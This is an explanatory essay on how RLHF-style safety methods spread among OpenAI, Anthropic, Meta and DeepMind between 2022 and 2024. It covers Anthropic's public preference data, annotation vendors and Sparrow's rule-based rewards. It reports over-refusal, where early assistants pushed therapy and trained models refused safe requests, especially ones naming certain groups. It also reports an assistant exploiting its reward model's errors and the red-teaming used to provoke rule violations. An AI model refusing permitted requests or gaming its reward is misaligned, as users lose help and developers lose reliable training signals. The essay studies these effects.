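# How safety-labeled post-training methods spread between rival AI developers, 2022–2024

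## What the methods are and how to tell who carried them

Post-training is everything a developer does to a language model after its initial training on text to make it behave as the developer wants. Between 2022 and 2024, several post-training methods that researchers had first published as safety or alignment work became standard at rival AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. (In this literature, alignment means getting an AI system to do what its developers or users intend.) The methods include learning from human preferences, scoring replies against written rules, keeping a separate reward model for safety, and AI feedback, which replaces some human judgments with a language model's. Most are variations on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

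### The training procedure

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, a word or piece of a word, given the tokens before it. In pretraining, developers adjust the model to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. The resulting model is good at continuing text but poor at answering people. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, gives an example with the prompt "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model of the same size, gave his name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

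The usual first step after pretraining is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which people write example replies and the developer trains the model to imitate them. This works, but good examples are slow and expensive to write, and for qualities like tone or harmlessness there is seldom one correct reply to imitate. Comparing two replies is often much easier than writing an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. So developers collect preference data, which are records of which reply to a prompt a rater judged better.

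They then train a reward model on those records. This is typically a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it puts out a single number, the reward *r*, for a prompt and a reply. The standard assumption, which statisticians know as the Bradley–Terry model, is that the probability of a rater choosing one reply over another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

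Training minimizes the loss −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), averaged over all pairs. If the reward model gives 1.5 to the reply the rater chose and 0.5 to the other, the difference is 1, σ(1) is about 0.73, and the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. With the two scores swapped, the difference is −1, σ(−1) is about 0.27, and the loss rises to about 1.31. Each training step adjusts the reward model's parameters to lower the loss, which raises the chosen reply's score relative to the other's.

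Adding 10 to both scores would change nothing, because the formula uses only the difference between them. A reward of 2 therefore has no meaning by itself, and a 2 from one reward model is not comparable with a 2 from another. This is a practical problem when a company wants to combine several reward models.

In the last step the model writes replies to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (for years usually proximal policy optimization, or PPO) makes high-scoring replies more probable. The trouble is that the reward model only approximates the raters. If the developer optimizes against it without restraint, training starts to favor replies that score well and are no good. The usual remedy is a penalty for drifting away from the fine-tuned model that the process started with. Instead of the reward alone, the developer maximizes the average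 of

r(x, y) − β log [π_new(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x)],

where x is the prompt, y the reply, and π the probability that each version of the model gives to that reply. Averaged over the new model's replies, the log ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is why practitioners speak of a "KL penalty". Take a reply with a reward of 1.0 that the new model is four times as likely to write as the old one was. Log 4 is about 1.39. With β set at 0.2 the penalty is 0.28, and the reply is worth 0.72. A larger β keeps the model closer to home.

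For a few years, the standard approach, as Lambert calls it, combined fine-tuning, a reward model and reinforcement learning. Developers have since changed much of it. Direct preference optimization, introduced in 2023, trains on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. By March 2026, Lambert saw computing effort shifting toward rewarding results that a program can check exactly, such as the answer to a math problem. Developers still used human preferences, but most of the industry's attention had moved elsewhere.

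### Where things stood in early 2022

Researchers used human comparisons to train agents on Atari games in 2017 and first applied the idea to language models in 2019. Two papers published a month apart in the spring of 2022 turned it into a method for training general-purpose assistants.

The first was OpenAI's. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the whole procedure to the language model GPT-3 and named the result InstructGPT. About 40 contractors, hired through Upwork and the data-labeling company Scale AI, wrote example replies and ranked between four and nine model replies per prompt. Most of the prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions of the model. Raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the GPT-3 of the same size 85 percent of the time, and they preferred even a 1.3-billion-parameter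 InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Training the large InstructGPT took only 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3.

InstructGPT was not trained to refuse anything. Raters prioritized helpfulness during training, and the finished model generally followed harmful instructions as well as harmless ones. When told to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. These limits matter when people describe the 2022 recipe as a safety technique.

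Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded in 2021, did train for refusal. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected two sets of comparisons, which Anthropic released publicly. For helpfulness, crowdworkers picked the better of two replies. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful of the two. The two goals conflicted. A reward model trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance on the other, but training on a mixture of both worked, and worked better as models grew.

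Both groups presented this as alignment research and defined an aligned model as helpful, honest and harmless, criteria that Ouyang and colleagues took from Anthropic's *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). Both also tried to show that the method would not put a developer at a disadvantage through an "alignment tax", the performance a model loses by being aligned. "Any technique with a high tax might not see adoption," Ouyang and colleagues wrote, and they reduced the losses they had seen on standard language tests by mixing some pretraining text into the last stage of training. Bai and colleagues reported that small models did worse after RLHF, but that their 13- and 52-billion-parameter models did better than before on tests without worked examples in the prompt. They concluded that there was little reason to deploy a model without such training, which a product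 manager at a rival company would read as a recommendation to use it.

### Whether preference training is safety work

A safety-labeled method is one whose first publication presented it as a way to make models safer or better aligned, whatever else it proved useful for. The definition depends on presentation because a method's mechanics don't determine whether it counts as safety work. Ouyang and colleagues noted that companies routinely fine-tune deployed models on human data. They thought their own work differed in its purpose, which was to advance the alignment of general-purpose systems and not just to fit a model to one company's needs. The definition also requires a judgment about which publication came first. Lambert, for example, starts the history of RLHF in 2008 with TAMER, a system in which people scored an agent's actions.

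People in the safety community disagree sharply about whether the safety label was deserved. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, defended the work he had done at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. The schemes he cared about most, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, all require training a model on expensive human evaluations, which most machine learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought impractical. His main argument was that somebody had to show that the simple version worked before anyone could study where it broke down.

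The main objection is that RLHF made AI products better and so sped up the race to build more powerful systems. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, published in January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Christiano replied that RLHF was not very important commercially, that imitating good examples worked nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered to them. One commenter found this baffling, because they thought RLHF was about the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT's success was worth something like $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano attributed that success to the chat format, easy access, and several years of progress that the public had not noticed.

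Neither had a clean test. The closest thing was a comparison between two OpenAI models. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning and text-davinci-003 with PPO against a reward model. Christiano judged the difference modest, but others in the thread observed that OpenAI might have changed the training data as well. The critic later cited the erratic behavior of Microsoft's Bing chatbot as a sign of what happens to a product without RLHF, but this relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it. Christiano thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks, while the critic put ChatGPT's effect closer to eight to sixteen weeks. These are guesses, and both men's positions depend much more on whether rival companies would have built RLHF without the safety researchers, which can be investigated.

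The critic thought other labs would not have developed RLHF without the safety researchers. He argued that no other capabilities-focused lab had its own RLHF pipeline except Anthropic, which he didn't count because so many of its people came from OpenAI. That claim was too strong, since DeepMind had published Sparrow, a dialogue agent trained on human preferences, in September 2022. But Geoffrey Irving, who had started OpenAI's language-model fine-tuning team, had moved to DeepMind by then, so Sparrow is hardly independent evidence against the critic. Another commenter argued that the safety researchers' work made no difference if others would have done it anyway, and did harm if they would not have. I doubt many engineers would accept the first half of that argument, and Christiano did not. He answered that the main effect of most research is to make things happen earlier.

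In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether benchmarks labeled as safety benchmarks measure anything other than general ability. They computed a capabilities score for each of 26 chat models from tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning, then correlated it with the models' results on safety benchmarks. For MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, two common measures of alignment with human preferences, the correlations were 78.7 and 62.1 percent. Ordinary capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 67.5 percent on average. By that standard, a human-preference score is close to a measure of general capability.

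Ren and colleagues compared finished models rather than training one model with and without RLHF, so they did not measure the method's effect. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena also mostly reward helpfulness. The same analysis found a correlation of −31.4 percent between capability and resistance to human-written jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's refusals, so more capable models were if anything somewhat easier to break. Training a model to refuse may well differ from training it to please, even with the same loss function.

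Their sociological point is harder to dismiss. They write that research from safety teams or famous safety researchers tends to count as safety research by default, even when different authors and slightly different framing would make it an ordinary capabilities paper. Christiano would probably agree in part, since he wrote in the same post that improving RLHF is not automatically alignment work and needs an argument that it addresses some important failure.

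### Four questions, and the evidence for answering them

If a label can follow the author list, then it matters who took up a method at the next company, and why. Four questions help to find out:

1. Where did the idea first appear in print?
2. Whom does the adopting company credit with putting it into its models? (Call this group the receiving team.)
3. Where did that group sit? A safety team's stated task is preventing harm or misalignment, and a product team's is shipping a model or service.
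4. Had people from the originating company already arrived?

The first is usually easy to establish. The evidence for the others is mainly author lists, citations, contribution statements and interviews, each of which is weaker than it seems.

An author list shows who worked on a paper but rarely which team they were on. InstructGPT is an exception. In a first-page note, Ouyang and colleagues describe it as a joint project of OpenAI's Alignment team, led by Ryan Lowe and Jan Leike. Even this doesn't clearly separate safety work from product work, because Christiano remembers Lowe's group as having split off from his own team to apply RLHF in production. According to another note, Amanda Askell did her part of the work while at OpenAI but now worked at Anthropic. Without that note, a reader would assume she was still at OpenAI in March 2022. Even when an author list proves that a researcher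 was at a new employer, it doesn't prove that they brought the method with them.

Citations show only that the authors knew of earlier work by the time they published. The method is very unlikely to have passed from OpenAI to Anthropic through the InstructGPT paper, even though Bai and colleagues discuss it at some length. Anthropic's paper appeared only a month later and describes several rounds of data collection, with models retrained about once a week. The method more likely came through Dario Amodei, one of Anthropic's authors, who had been Christiano's manager at OpenAI in 2017 and had talked him into using real human feedback in the first RLHF project. Citations can also miss a transfer, since a company that publishes little about its training can use a rival's method and cite nobody.

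Contribution statements are more specific. *Constitutional AI* (2022), the Anthropic paper that introduced training on a short list of written principles, credits Jared Kaplan with developing the main ideas in discussion with Yuntao Bai, Askell and Saurav Kadavath, and credits Andy Jones and Kamal Ndousse with building the core reinforcement learning infrastructure. This is good evidence about who did what, but the statement doesn't identify teams or cover any later work at Anthropic to put the method into a product. Authors also write these statements themselves, by agreement with colleagues they have to keep working with.

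Interviews and recollections can supply the motives and internal reorganizations that papers leave out. Their reliability depends on what the speaker was in a position to know. Christiano is a first-hand witness to OpenAI's work up to the start of 2021, when he left. He could write only that he thought John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, which came later. On *RLHF 201*, an episode of the Latent Space podcast, Lambert said that Meta's Llama 2 paper reads as though skeptical language researchers had been surprised by how well RLHF worked, and that any major company without an RLHF team was realizing it needed one. He knows the field well, but he was then at the Allen Institute for AI and had come from Hugging Face, not Meta. His impression is a good reason to check Meta's own credits, but it doesn't establish who at Meta decided to use RLHF.

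## Anthropic's public preference data and the annotation vendors

*LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) documents one link between Anthropic and Meta. It lists 122,387 "helpful" and 43,966 "harmless" comparisons from Anthropic among the data for the reward models behind Meta's chat model. Anthropic had begun publishing these comparisons online in April 2022, and any competitor could download them.

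### How Anthropic collected the comparisons

Bai and colleagues built a chat window where crowdworkers typed a message and got two replies, nearly always from models with 52 billion parameters. The worker picked one and the conversation continued from there, so a typical conversation produced about four comparisons. Workers on the helpfulness task could ask for help with anything involving text, and Anthropic told them to reward honesty as well as usefulness. Workers on the harmlessness task tried to get the model to use toxic language or to help with something like a bank robbery. They picked the worse reply, so Anthropic trained its reward models to favor the other one. Workers also marked how strongly they preferred a reply, and Anthropic discarded the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally.

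Most of the data came from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and the rest from people hired through Upwork. At one stage, about 20 people produced about 80 percent of the data. Anthropic decided whom to keep mainly by reading their conversations, assuming that people who wrote well would also judge well. It didn't define harm for them because it wanted varied data and hoped to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd. When Anthropic's researchers labeled about 320 of the comparisons themselves, they agreed with the workers only about 63 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

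The comparisons came in three batches, as the models behind the chat window improved:

| Batch | Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A model trained to imitate its own behavior under a helpful, honest and harmless prompt | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | The best of (usually) 16 candidate replies, as scored by an early reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
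| Online | RLHF models, retrained about once a week for five weeks | 22,000 | none |

The totals are close to Meta's later count. Nearly all the harmlessness comparisons are in the first batch, in which people chose between replies from Anthropic's weakest assistant. The data therefore contains very few judgments about how a well-trained model should handle a harmful request.

### What Anthropic found

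Crowdworkers preferred the final assistant's replies to those of professional writers about 57 percent of the time, although Bai and colleagues thought many of the writers' prompts were easy.

The experiment on fresh data was more useful to anyone hoping to copy the method. Anthropic trained one model on about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons from the base batch, and another on the same number drawn equally from all three batches. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second. A further experiment suggests why. The researchers split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained an assistant against only one of them. The two reward models gave the assistant similar scores for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training consistently gave higher scores than the other, which means the assistant was exploiting that model's errors.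 New comparisons of the latest model's replies can help correct such errors.

The tension between helpfulness and harmlessness also showed up in the assistants. Early versions recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues blamed their own data collection. A model can easily learn to say "I can't answer that", which scores very well on a harmful request, while learning to be helpful is hard. And because workers always continued with the worse reply, the later turns of a conversation almost never contained a good answer to a harmful request. The researchers had hoped for a model that explains what is wrong with a request and tries to talk the user out of it, which they called a "hostage negotiator", but the model learned little from the data except what to avoid.

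Anthropic partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in the reinforcement learning stage. Larger models were also less affected. When the researchers gave harmlessness ten times as much weight in training a reward model, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4 percent for a 13-million-parameter model but by only 1.5 percent for a 52-billion-parameter model. The researchers advised others to have workers pick the better reply in both tasks.

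### Why Anthropic gave the data away

Anthropic wanted other developers to use the data. Bai and colleagues argued that safety would suffer if companies kept knowledge about alignment to themselves or made it part of a "commercial moat". They said companies should share alignment data openly and keep it separate from commercial data. They accepted that language models can do harm, but wrote that "no such argument can be made for alignment data."

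The same paper contains the counterargument that anyone who can train a model to be harmless can also train it to be harmful by flipping the sign of the reward. This had already happened by accident in an early experiment with GPT-2, when a bug reversed the reward and produced a fluent model that optimized for negative sentiment.

Anthropic released the helpfulness comparisons with the paper and promised the harmlessness ones for later. In August 2022 it added 38,961 transcripts of workers' attacks on its models to the same online repository. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) gives the case for and against releasing the transcripts. The first drawback it lists is that people could use the data to train harmful agents. In favor of release, it notes that few outside groups could afford to collect such data, since the crowdworkers alone had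 cost at least $60,000 and the full cost was at least ten times higher. Anthropic also consulted representatives of three companies deploying language models, who generally favored release.

The documentation for the transcripts warns of discussions of abuse, violence and self-harm, restricts the data to research and to building classifiers of harmful text, and rules out training more harmful models. It attributes the transcripts to Anthropic's Societal Impacts and Alignment research groups, which makes their origin unusually clear. It does not cover the comparisons that other companies trained on, including Meta, which used them for a model that it offered to businesses. Later users describe the terms for the comparisons differently. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) lists them under the MIT license, which allows commercial use, while *Enabling Language Models to Implicitly Learn Self-Improvement*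 (2023) describes them as "allowed for research purposes".

### Who used it, and for what

Meta first used public datasets, including Anthropic's, to start training its reward models while it collected its own comparisons. Touvron and colleagues saw no sign that the outside data caused harm, so they kept it, and they trained the safety reward model on all of Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons. Meta eventually collected more than 1.4 million comparisons of its own, and Anthropic's made up less than 6 percent of the total. Anthropic's data probably saved Meta some time at the beginning, but it seems unlikely that Llama 2 depended on it.

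Elsewhere, researchers used the data mostly to test new algorithms. Google researchers used it in their experiments with AI feedback, and the paper that introduced direct preference optimization used it as one of its test cases. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, surveyed 100 prominent papers citing Bai and colleagues and found that fewer than half were about safety. Some researchers left out the safety data altogether. *Enabling Language Models to Implicitly Learn Self-Improvement*, for example, kept only the helpful comparisons and divided them among supervised fine-tuning, reward modeling and reinforcement learning. The dataset, which an alignment group had released to make models safer, had become a standard source of general human preference data.

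### What a company gets when it downloads the data

A company that trains on the harmlessness comparisons adopts the workers' idea of harm, including its oddities. Every comparison counts the same in training, whether the worker tried to elicit instructions for violent crimes or asked what the model would write in alphabet soup.

Chehbouni and colleagues read a random tenth of the harmlessness conversations, about 4,200, and judged the preferred reply in each. Only 11.8 percent of these replies declined for safety reasons or explained the problem. Another 44.5 percent were harmless because the model had failed, for instance by repeating the question or producing gibberish. The remaining 43.7 percent were harmful, and workers had preferred them only because they found the alternative worse. A result like this is unsurprising given a weak model and a task that rewards finding its worst behavior.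 Still, a reward model trained on such pairs can learn to favor confused replies to difficult questions.

To see what a model would learn from the data, the auditors trained three small, older models without extensive safety training and measured over-refusal, the refusal of safe requests. After training on the helpful data alone, GPT-2 refused almost nothing. After training on the full dataset, it refused 61 percent of unsafe prompts and 34 percent of safe ones. The refusal rate was 92 percent for safe prompts mentioning African Americans and 30 percent for those mentioning the young. The auditors suspected that the models had learned to associate certain groups with harm, since words like "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmless part of the data. When they removed every conversation whose prompt named one of 50 groups, over-refusal fell in two of the three models and rose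 slightly in the third.

These figures probably overstate the danger for a large developer. The auditors detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so a confused apology counted as a refusal. Bai and colleagues had also found that bigger models cope better with the two goals. But whatever the model's size, the file records only which reply a worker chose, not whether either was acceptable. Meta's annotators recorded both. In 35 percent of Meta's safety comparisons both replies were unsafe, so Meta had the same problem but could identify the comparisons affected.

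Anthropic's public dataset omitted much of what made its annotation process work. Anthropic talked to its regular workers daily on Slack, including about difficult cases. Its paper reproduces the basic instructions and some of the longer guidance, but a company that wanted a consistent policy on a topic such as medical advice would have had to write one and train people to apply it. Meta wrote its own guidelines for helpfulness and safety.

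It is harder to tell whether Meta took its collection schedule from Anthropic. Like Anthropic, Meta collected comparisons in weekly batches and used them to train successive versions of its model. Meta's researchers read Anthropic's paper and could have learned the practice from it. But Touvron and colleagues explain the schedule by saying that a reward model becomes unreliable as the chat model changes, and for this they cite a 2020 paper by Thomas Scialom, one of Llama 2's lead authors. Meta may well have arrived at weekly collection independently.

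### The companies that sell human judgments

Meta needed about a million comparisons, and by 2023 several companies were selling them. A supplier that sells to rival developers might also pass on what it has learned about how to collect good data. There is fairly good evidence that rival developers shared suppliers, but almost none that the suppliers passed on this knowledge.

Scale AI, which had earlier labeled data for self-driving cars and the military, was the largest annotation vendor. In *Alignment-as-a-service*, a February 2024 post in his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert quoted a Forbes report that put the company's total annualized revenue at $750 million in late 2023, up from about $250 million in early 2022, and attributed the growth to demand for RLHF data. In an earlier Latent Space episode about Llama 2, he and the other speakers had estimated that the comparisons Meta reported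 for that model alone cost roughly $6–10 million. Lambert also observed that RLHF had for a time looked like a limited market for safety-conscious developers, but that buyers now wanted it for capabilities such as mathematics.

The documentation of who bought from whom varies a good deal:

- **OpenAI and Scale AI.** This is the firmest case, since Ouyang and colleagues name Scale as one of the two sources of their contractors for InstructGPT.
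- **Anthropic and Surge AI.** Lambert reports that Surge, a smaller competitor, had won some of Anthropic's business. He quotes Ethan Perez, an Anthropic researcher, from what he calls "flashy editorials" about the company. A named customer is decent evidence of a sale, though not of the quality of the product.
- **Meta and Scale AI.** Lambert had heard rumors that Scale worked with every major lab "from Meta to OpenAI" and treats Meta as a typical large customer. Touvron and colleagues confirm that Meta used vendors, in the plural. The relationship is likely, but this is weaker evidence than OpenAI's own paper.

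OpenAI and Anthropic both recruited annotators through outside platforms, including Upwork, so Lambert's statement that the InstructGPT and Anthropic papers mention in-house annotators is misleading. The same freelancer could have worked for OpenAI and then for Anthropic, but nobody has shown that this happened.

The vendors clearly sold labeling capacity. Anthropic had spent months finding good workers, building an interface and answering questions on Slack. With Surge, Perez said, collecting human data was closer to "launching a job on a cluster". A company with enough money could therefore start preference training without first building a workforce, whether or not the vendor shared anything about its other customers.

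Vendors could also have passed know-how between clients by reusing prompts, moving experienced annotators between projects, or advising new clients on what had worked elsewhere. Lambert wrote that if he were buying data, one of his first demands would be that the vendor not sell the prompts to other customers. Anthropic told workers in its instructions for the harmlessness task that the project was confidential. These precautions imply that leaks were possible, but they are not evidence that one occurred. Resold comparisons would also be of limited use, because developers want judgments of their own latest model's replies.

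The most suggestive finding comes from Meta, where Touvron and colleagues noticed that example replies from different vendors and annotation platforms could lead to "markedly different downstream model performance". Some suppliers were therefore doing something better than others. They may have learned it from another AI company or hired better writers, but Meta's account lacks the detail to tell which.

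## DeepMind's Sparrow and its rule-by-rule feedback

Anthropic let its crowdworkers decide what counted as harmful. Five months after Anthropic's paper, DeepMind, then a separate subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, published *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022). Its researchers instead wrote 23 rules for a chatbot named Sparrow, asked people to try to make it break one rule at a time, and trained a model to detect violations.

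Sparrow answers factual questions and follow-ups, and can search Google for evidence. The researchers chose this task partly because success and harm are easier to define when a user wants information than in open-ended chat. They started with Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, and gave it a hand-written prompt containing a sample conversation with a well-behaved assistant. They used this prompted model, without further training, as their baseline.

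### The rules and the raters

Each rule, typically something like "Do not make statements which are threatening," is short enough for a rater to apply without reading the others. The rules cover stereotypes, hate and harassment, pretending to be human, and misinformation, which includes giving medical, legal or financial advice. Four more cover helpfulness, such as staying on topic. The researchers also added a general rule against harmful statements for an experiment.

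The baseline model seldom produced harmful language unless provoked, so its mistakes were a poor guide to what the harm rules should contain. The researchers instead based those rules on published surveys of language model risks, and consulted an in-house legal expert about the rules on professional advice. They did not try to make the list of rules complete and wrote that it would need substantial expansion before any real-world use.

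Raters had two main tasks. In one, they read an unfinished conversation and picked the best of several continuations. There were usually four, two of them with evidence from the web. In the other task, called adversarial probing, a rater saw a single rule, such as the one against making assumptions about the user, and tried to get Sparrow to break it in conversation. The same rater then marked, on a five-point scale with "unsure" in the middle, whether Sparrow had broken the rule. DeepMind collected 14,576 of these conversations. The raters all lived in the United Kingdom, spoke English as their first language and had a university degree.

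To test whether naming a rule helped raters elicit violations, the researchers collected 1,078 conversations with the baseline model. In about half, raters tried to make the model break one specific rule. In the rest, they tried to elicit any harmful statement, with the specific rules listed as examples. Raters given a specific rule were more likely to elicit a violation of it. The difference was especially large for financial advice, which raters rarely thought of even when the rule was listed as an example.

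Other raters then judged these conversations against every rule. Their agreement was 0.53 on whether Sparrow had broken any of the specific harm rules and 0.37 on whether it had broken the general one, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Neither figure is high, which limits how consistent a reward model trained on these judgments can be.

Sparrow's specific rules did not cover every harm. At least 19 of 566 conversations aimed at the general rule turned up harms outside them. Eugenio Zuccarelli, a data scientist at CVS Health, similarly objected in VentureBeat's *Why DeepMind isn't deploying its new AI chatbot* that nobody can think of every rule and that a fixed list goes out of date. Geoffrey Irving, one of Sparrow's three supervisors, expected a later version to need many more rules, with a few general ones at the top and detailed ones for particular cases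 beneath them. He also thought that DeepMind's researchers should not be the only people choosing the rules. One practical advantage of separate rules is that a developer with judgments on each can later change how much each counts.

### Two reward models

The rule reward model takes a dialogue x and a rule y and estimates r(x, y), the probability that Sparrow broke rule y at some point in x. It is a copy of Chinchilla that the researchers fine-tuned to answer a question. They put the conversation and the rule into a template that asks whether Sparrow followed the rule, then train the model to answer "Yes" or "No" as the rater did. Because the rule is part of the input, one model can handle all 23. The rule also comes near the end of the template, so the computer can process the conversation once and reuse that work for each rule. (OpenAI's later rule-based reward model is a different system,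 in which GPT-4 sorts a reply by a written rubric.)

The researchers compared this design with an ordinary safety classifier, which sees only the conversation and predicts whether it breaks any rule. They measured how often each classifier would rank a random rule-breaking conversation above a random acceptable one. The rate was 85 percent for the rule reward model and 77 percent for the ordinary classifier. With half the training data, the figures were 81 and 69 percent, so the rule reward model did better with half the data than the ordinary classifier did with all of it. Needing less data matters when collecting it means asking people to provoke abuse, but the test used only about 160 conversations.

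The preference reward model is a Bradley–Terry model trained on about 73,000 comparisons. The researchers added an irrelevant reply from another conversation to each comparison, which trained the model to give off-topic answers low scores. Raters could also mark every option as bad, in which case training pushed all the scores below zero.

Nearly a third of the comparisons came from GopherCite, an earlier DeepMind system that answered a single question, with no follow-ups, and supported its answer with a quotation from a web page. Sparrow extended GopherCite's method to conversations and showed raters the evidence so they could check claims without doing their own research. On GopherCite's test questions, raters preferred Sparrow's answers to GopherCite's 63 percent of the time, and the two systems supported their answers about equally often.

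### Choosing among eight replies

The simplest way to use the two reward models is to write several replies and show the user the best one. Sparrow writes four replies without searching. It also writes two search queries, takes two results for each, and writes one reply based on each result. It then scores all eight with the formula

R = [e^p / (e^p + e^a)] × (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ)^(1/n),

where p is the reply's preference score, a is the average preference score on a held-out set of examples, and fᵢ is the probability that the reply follows rule i, or 1 − r(x, i). The first factor equals σ(p − a), which under the Bradley–Terry assumption is the probability that a rater would prefer this reply to one with an average score. The second is the geometric mean of the rule scores.

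Suppose that a is 0 and there are three rules. One reply has a preference score of 1 and rule-following probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. Its first factor is about 0.73 and its second is the cube root of 0.162, or about 0.55, so their product is about 0.40. Another reply has a preference score of 0 and a probability of 0.95 on each rule. It gets 0.5 × 0.95, or about 0.48, and ranks higher. With an ordinary average of the rule probabilities, the first reply would have ranked higher, by 0.49 to 0.48. The geometric mean makes it harder for good behavior on two rules to compensate for breaking the third.

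This protection weakens as the list grows. If all 23 rules enter the formula and the first reply scores 0.95 on 22 of them and 0.2 on the last, its geometric mean is about 0.89. Its total is then 0.65, well above the duller reply's 0.48. The probability of following the last rule would have to drop to about 0.00015 before the duller reply won. Glaese and colleagues expected that hundreds or thousands of rules would require changes to the design of the reward model. The formula would need changing too, since a single serious violation among that many rules would hardly affect the score.

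### Training on the combined reward

Generating and scoring eight replies for each one the user sees takes a lot of computation. Reinforcement learning moves much of that computation into training, and DeepMind used both methods together.

DeepMind first trained Sparrow with supervised fine-tuning on replies that raters had preferred and on conversations in which it had followed the rules. During reinforcement learning, Sparrow responded to questions from an existing dataset and continued conversations it had partly completed with humans, including hostile ones. The researchers also prompted Chinchilla to write questions likely to cause trouble. Sparrow talked to itself as well, playing both user and assistant, and later continued some of those conversations.

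Each of its replies as the assistant earned

reward = normalized preference score + average normalized rule score − penalties for length and bad formatting.

Scores from different reward models are not comparable, so each score is normalized by subtracting a running average and dividing by a running standard deviation, a measure of spread. If recent preference scores have averaged 1 with a standard deviation of 2, a score of 3 becomes +1. If recent rule scores have averaged 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.05, a score of 0.95 also becomes +1, so the two count equally.

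This solution is convenient, but it makes the balance between pleasing raters and obeying the rules depend on how widely each set of scores varies. An unusually good answer can therefore offset an unusually bad violation, though nobody decided that it should. The researchers thought a better system would let developers adjust the balance after training. The reward also uses an ordinary average of the rule scores, so it penalizes a single bad violation even less than the reranking formula does.

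The rest of the procedure was fairly standard. DeepMind used the advantage actor-critic algorithm instead of PPO, and a KL penalty with a weight of 0.2 kept the model near its starting point.

### How well it worked

In the main safety result, raters got Sparrow to break the rule they were targeting in 8 percent of adversarial conversations. DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022) puts the baseline's rate at roughly three times that. The 8 percent excludes conversations where the rater was unsure and covers 18 of the 23 rules, leaving out the general ban on harm and the four helpfulness rules. It applies to the strongest version of Sparrow, which combined reinforcement learning with a choice among eight replies. Ordinary users would presumably cause fewer violations because they would not be trying to, though a determined attacker with more time than a paid rater might cause more.

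On factual questions, raters judged 78 percent of the answers that came with evidence to be both plausible and supported by it. Much of this came from reranking, which raised the fine-tuned model's score from 57 percent with a single reply to 76 percent with the best of eight. Reinforcement learning added two points, which is within the margin of error. A supported answer can still be wrong if the web page is wrong. Some of the researchers checked the facts in 100 ordinary conversations and rated about 80 percent of Sparrow's answers true or mostly true, but they warned that anyone looking for errors would easily find some.

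A separate experiment tested the rule reward on models that could neither search nor rerank. Training on the preference reward alone produced a model that raters liked much better than the baseline, but it broke the rules more often. Adding the rule reward reduced violations, and so did adding adversarial conversations to the training data. The model trained with both broke the rules least and was still clearly more popular than the baseline. This is good evidence that the rules contributed something that preference training did not. One reason may be that many raters who compared replies had never done the rule tasks and could unknowingly choose a reply that broke a rule.

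Training helped Sparrow follow some rules, but not those on stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, medical advice or legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suggested that this was because Sparrow often found persuasive web pages on medical or financial topics, or pages with stereotyped opinions, and because they had collected less data on these rules to protect the raters' well-being.

A shortage of data does not convincingly explain all five failures. DeepMind had 1,168 ratings for the medical advice rule and 1,022 for the legal advice rule, compared with 517 for threats and 284 for sexual aggression, neither of which is among the failures. The web pages seem a likelier cause for medical advice. The preference reward model gave high scores to factual answers with clear supporting evidence, so a reply that confidently repeated a health website's recommendations could earn a high preference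 score while breaking the medical advice rule.

Sparrow also became more biased in some respects. A chatbot can obey the rule against stereotypes in every reply and still rarely mention women when people ask about notable scientists, a pattern that a rater could not see in a single conversation. The researchers measured such patterns with sets of questions, scoring 0 for an even balance and 1 for always giving the stereotyped answer. On questions where the text did not contain enough information to answer, the average score rose from 0.05 before reinforcement learning to 0.10 after it, with increases in 10 of 11 categories. Much of the change came from Sparrow saying "I don't know" less often. Its accuracy on these questions fell from 87 to 65 percent, and its wrong guesses tended to follow the stereotype.

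Sparrow scored about the same as the baseline on a standard test of academic knowledge, so rival developers had little reason to fear that the method would make their models less capable. Collecting the ratings and scoring eight replies at a time would still cost them money.

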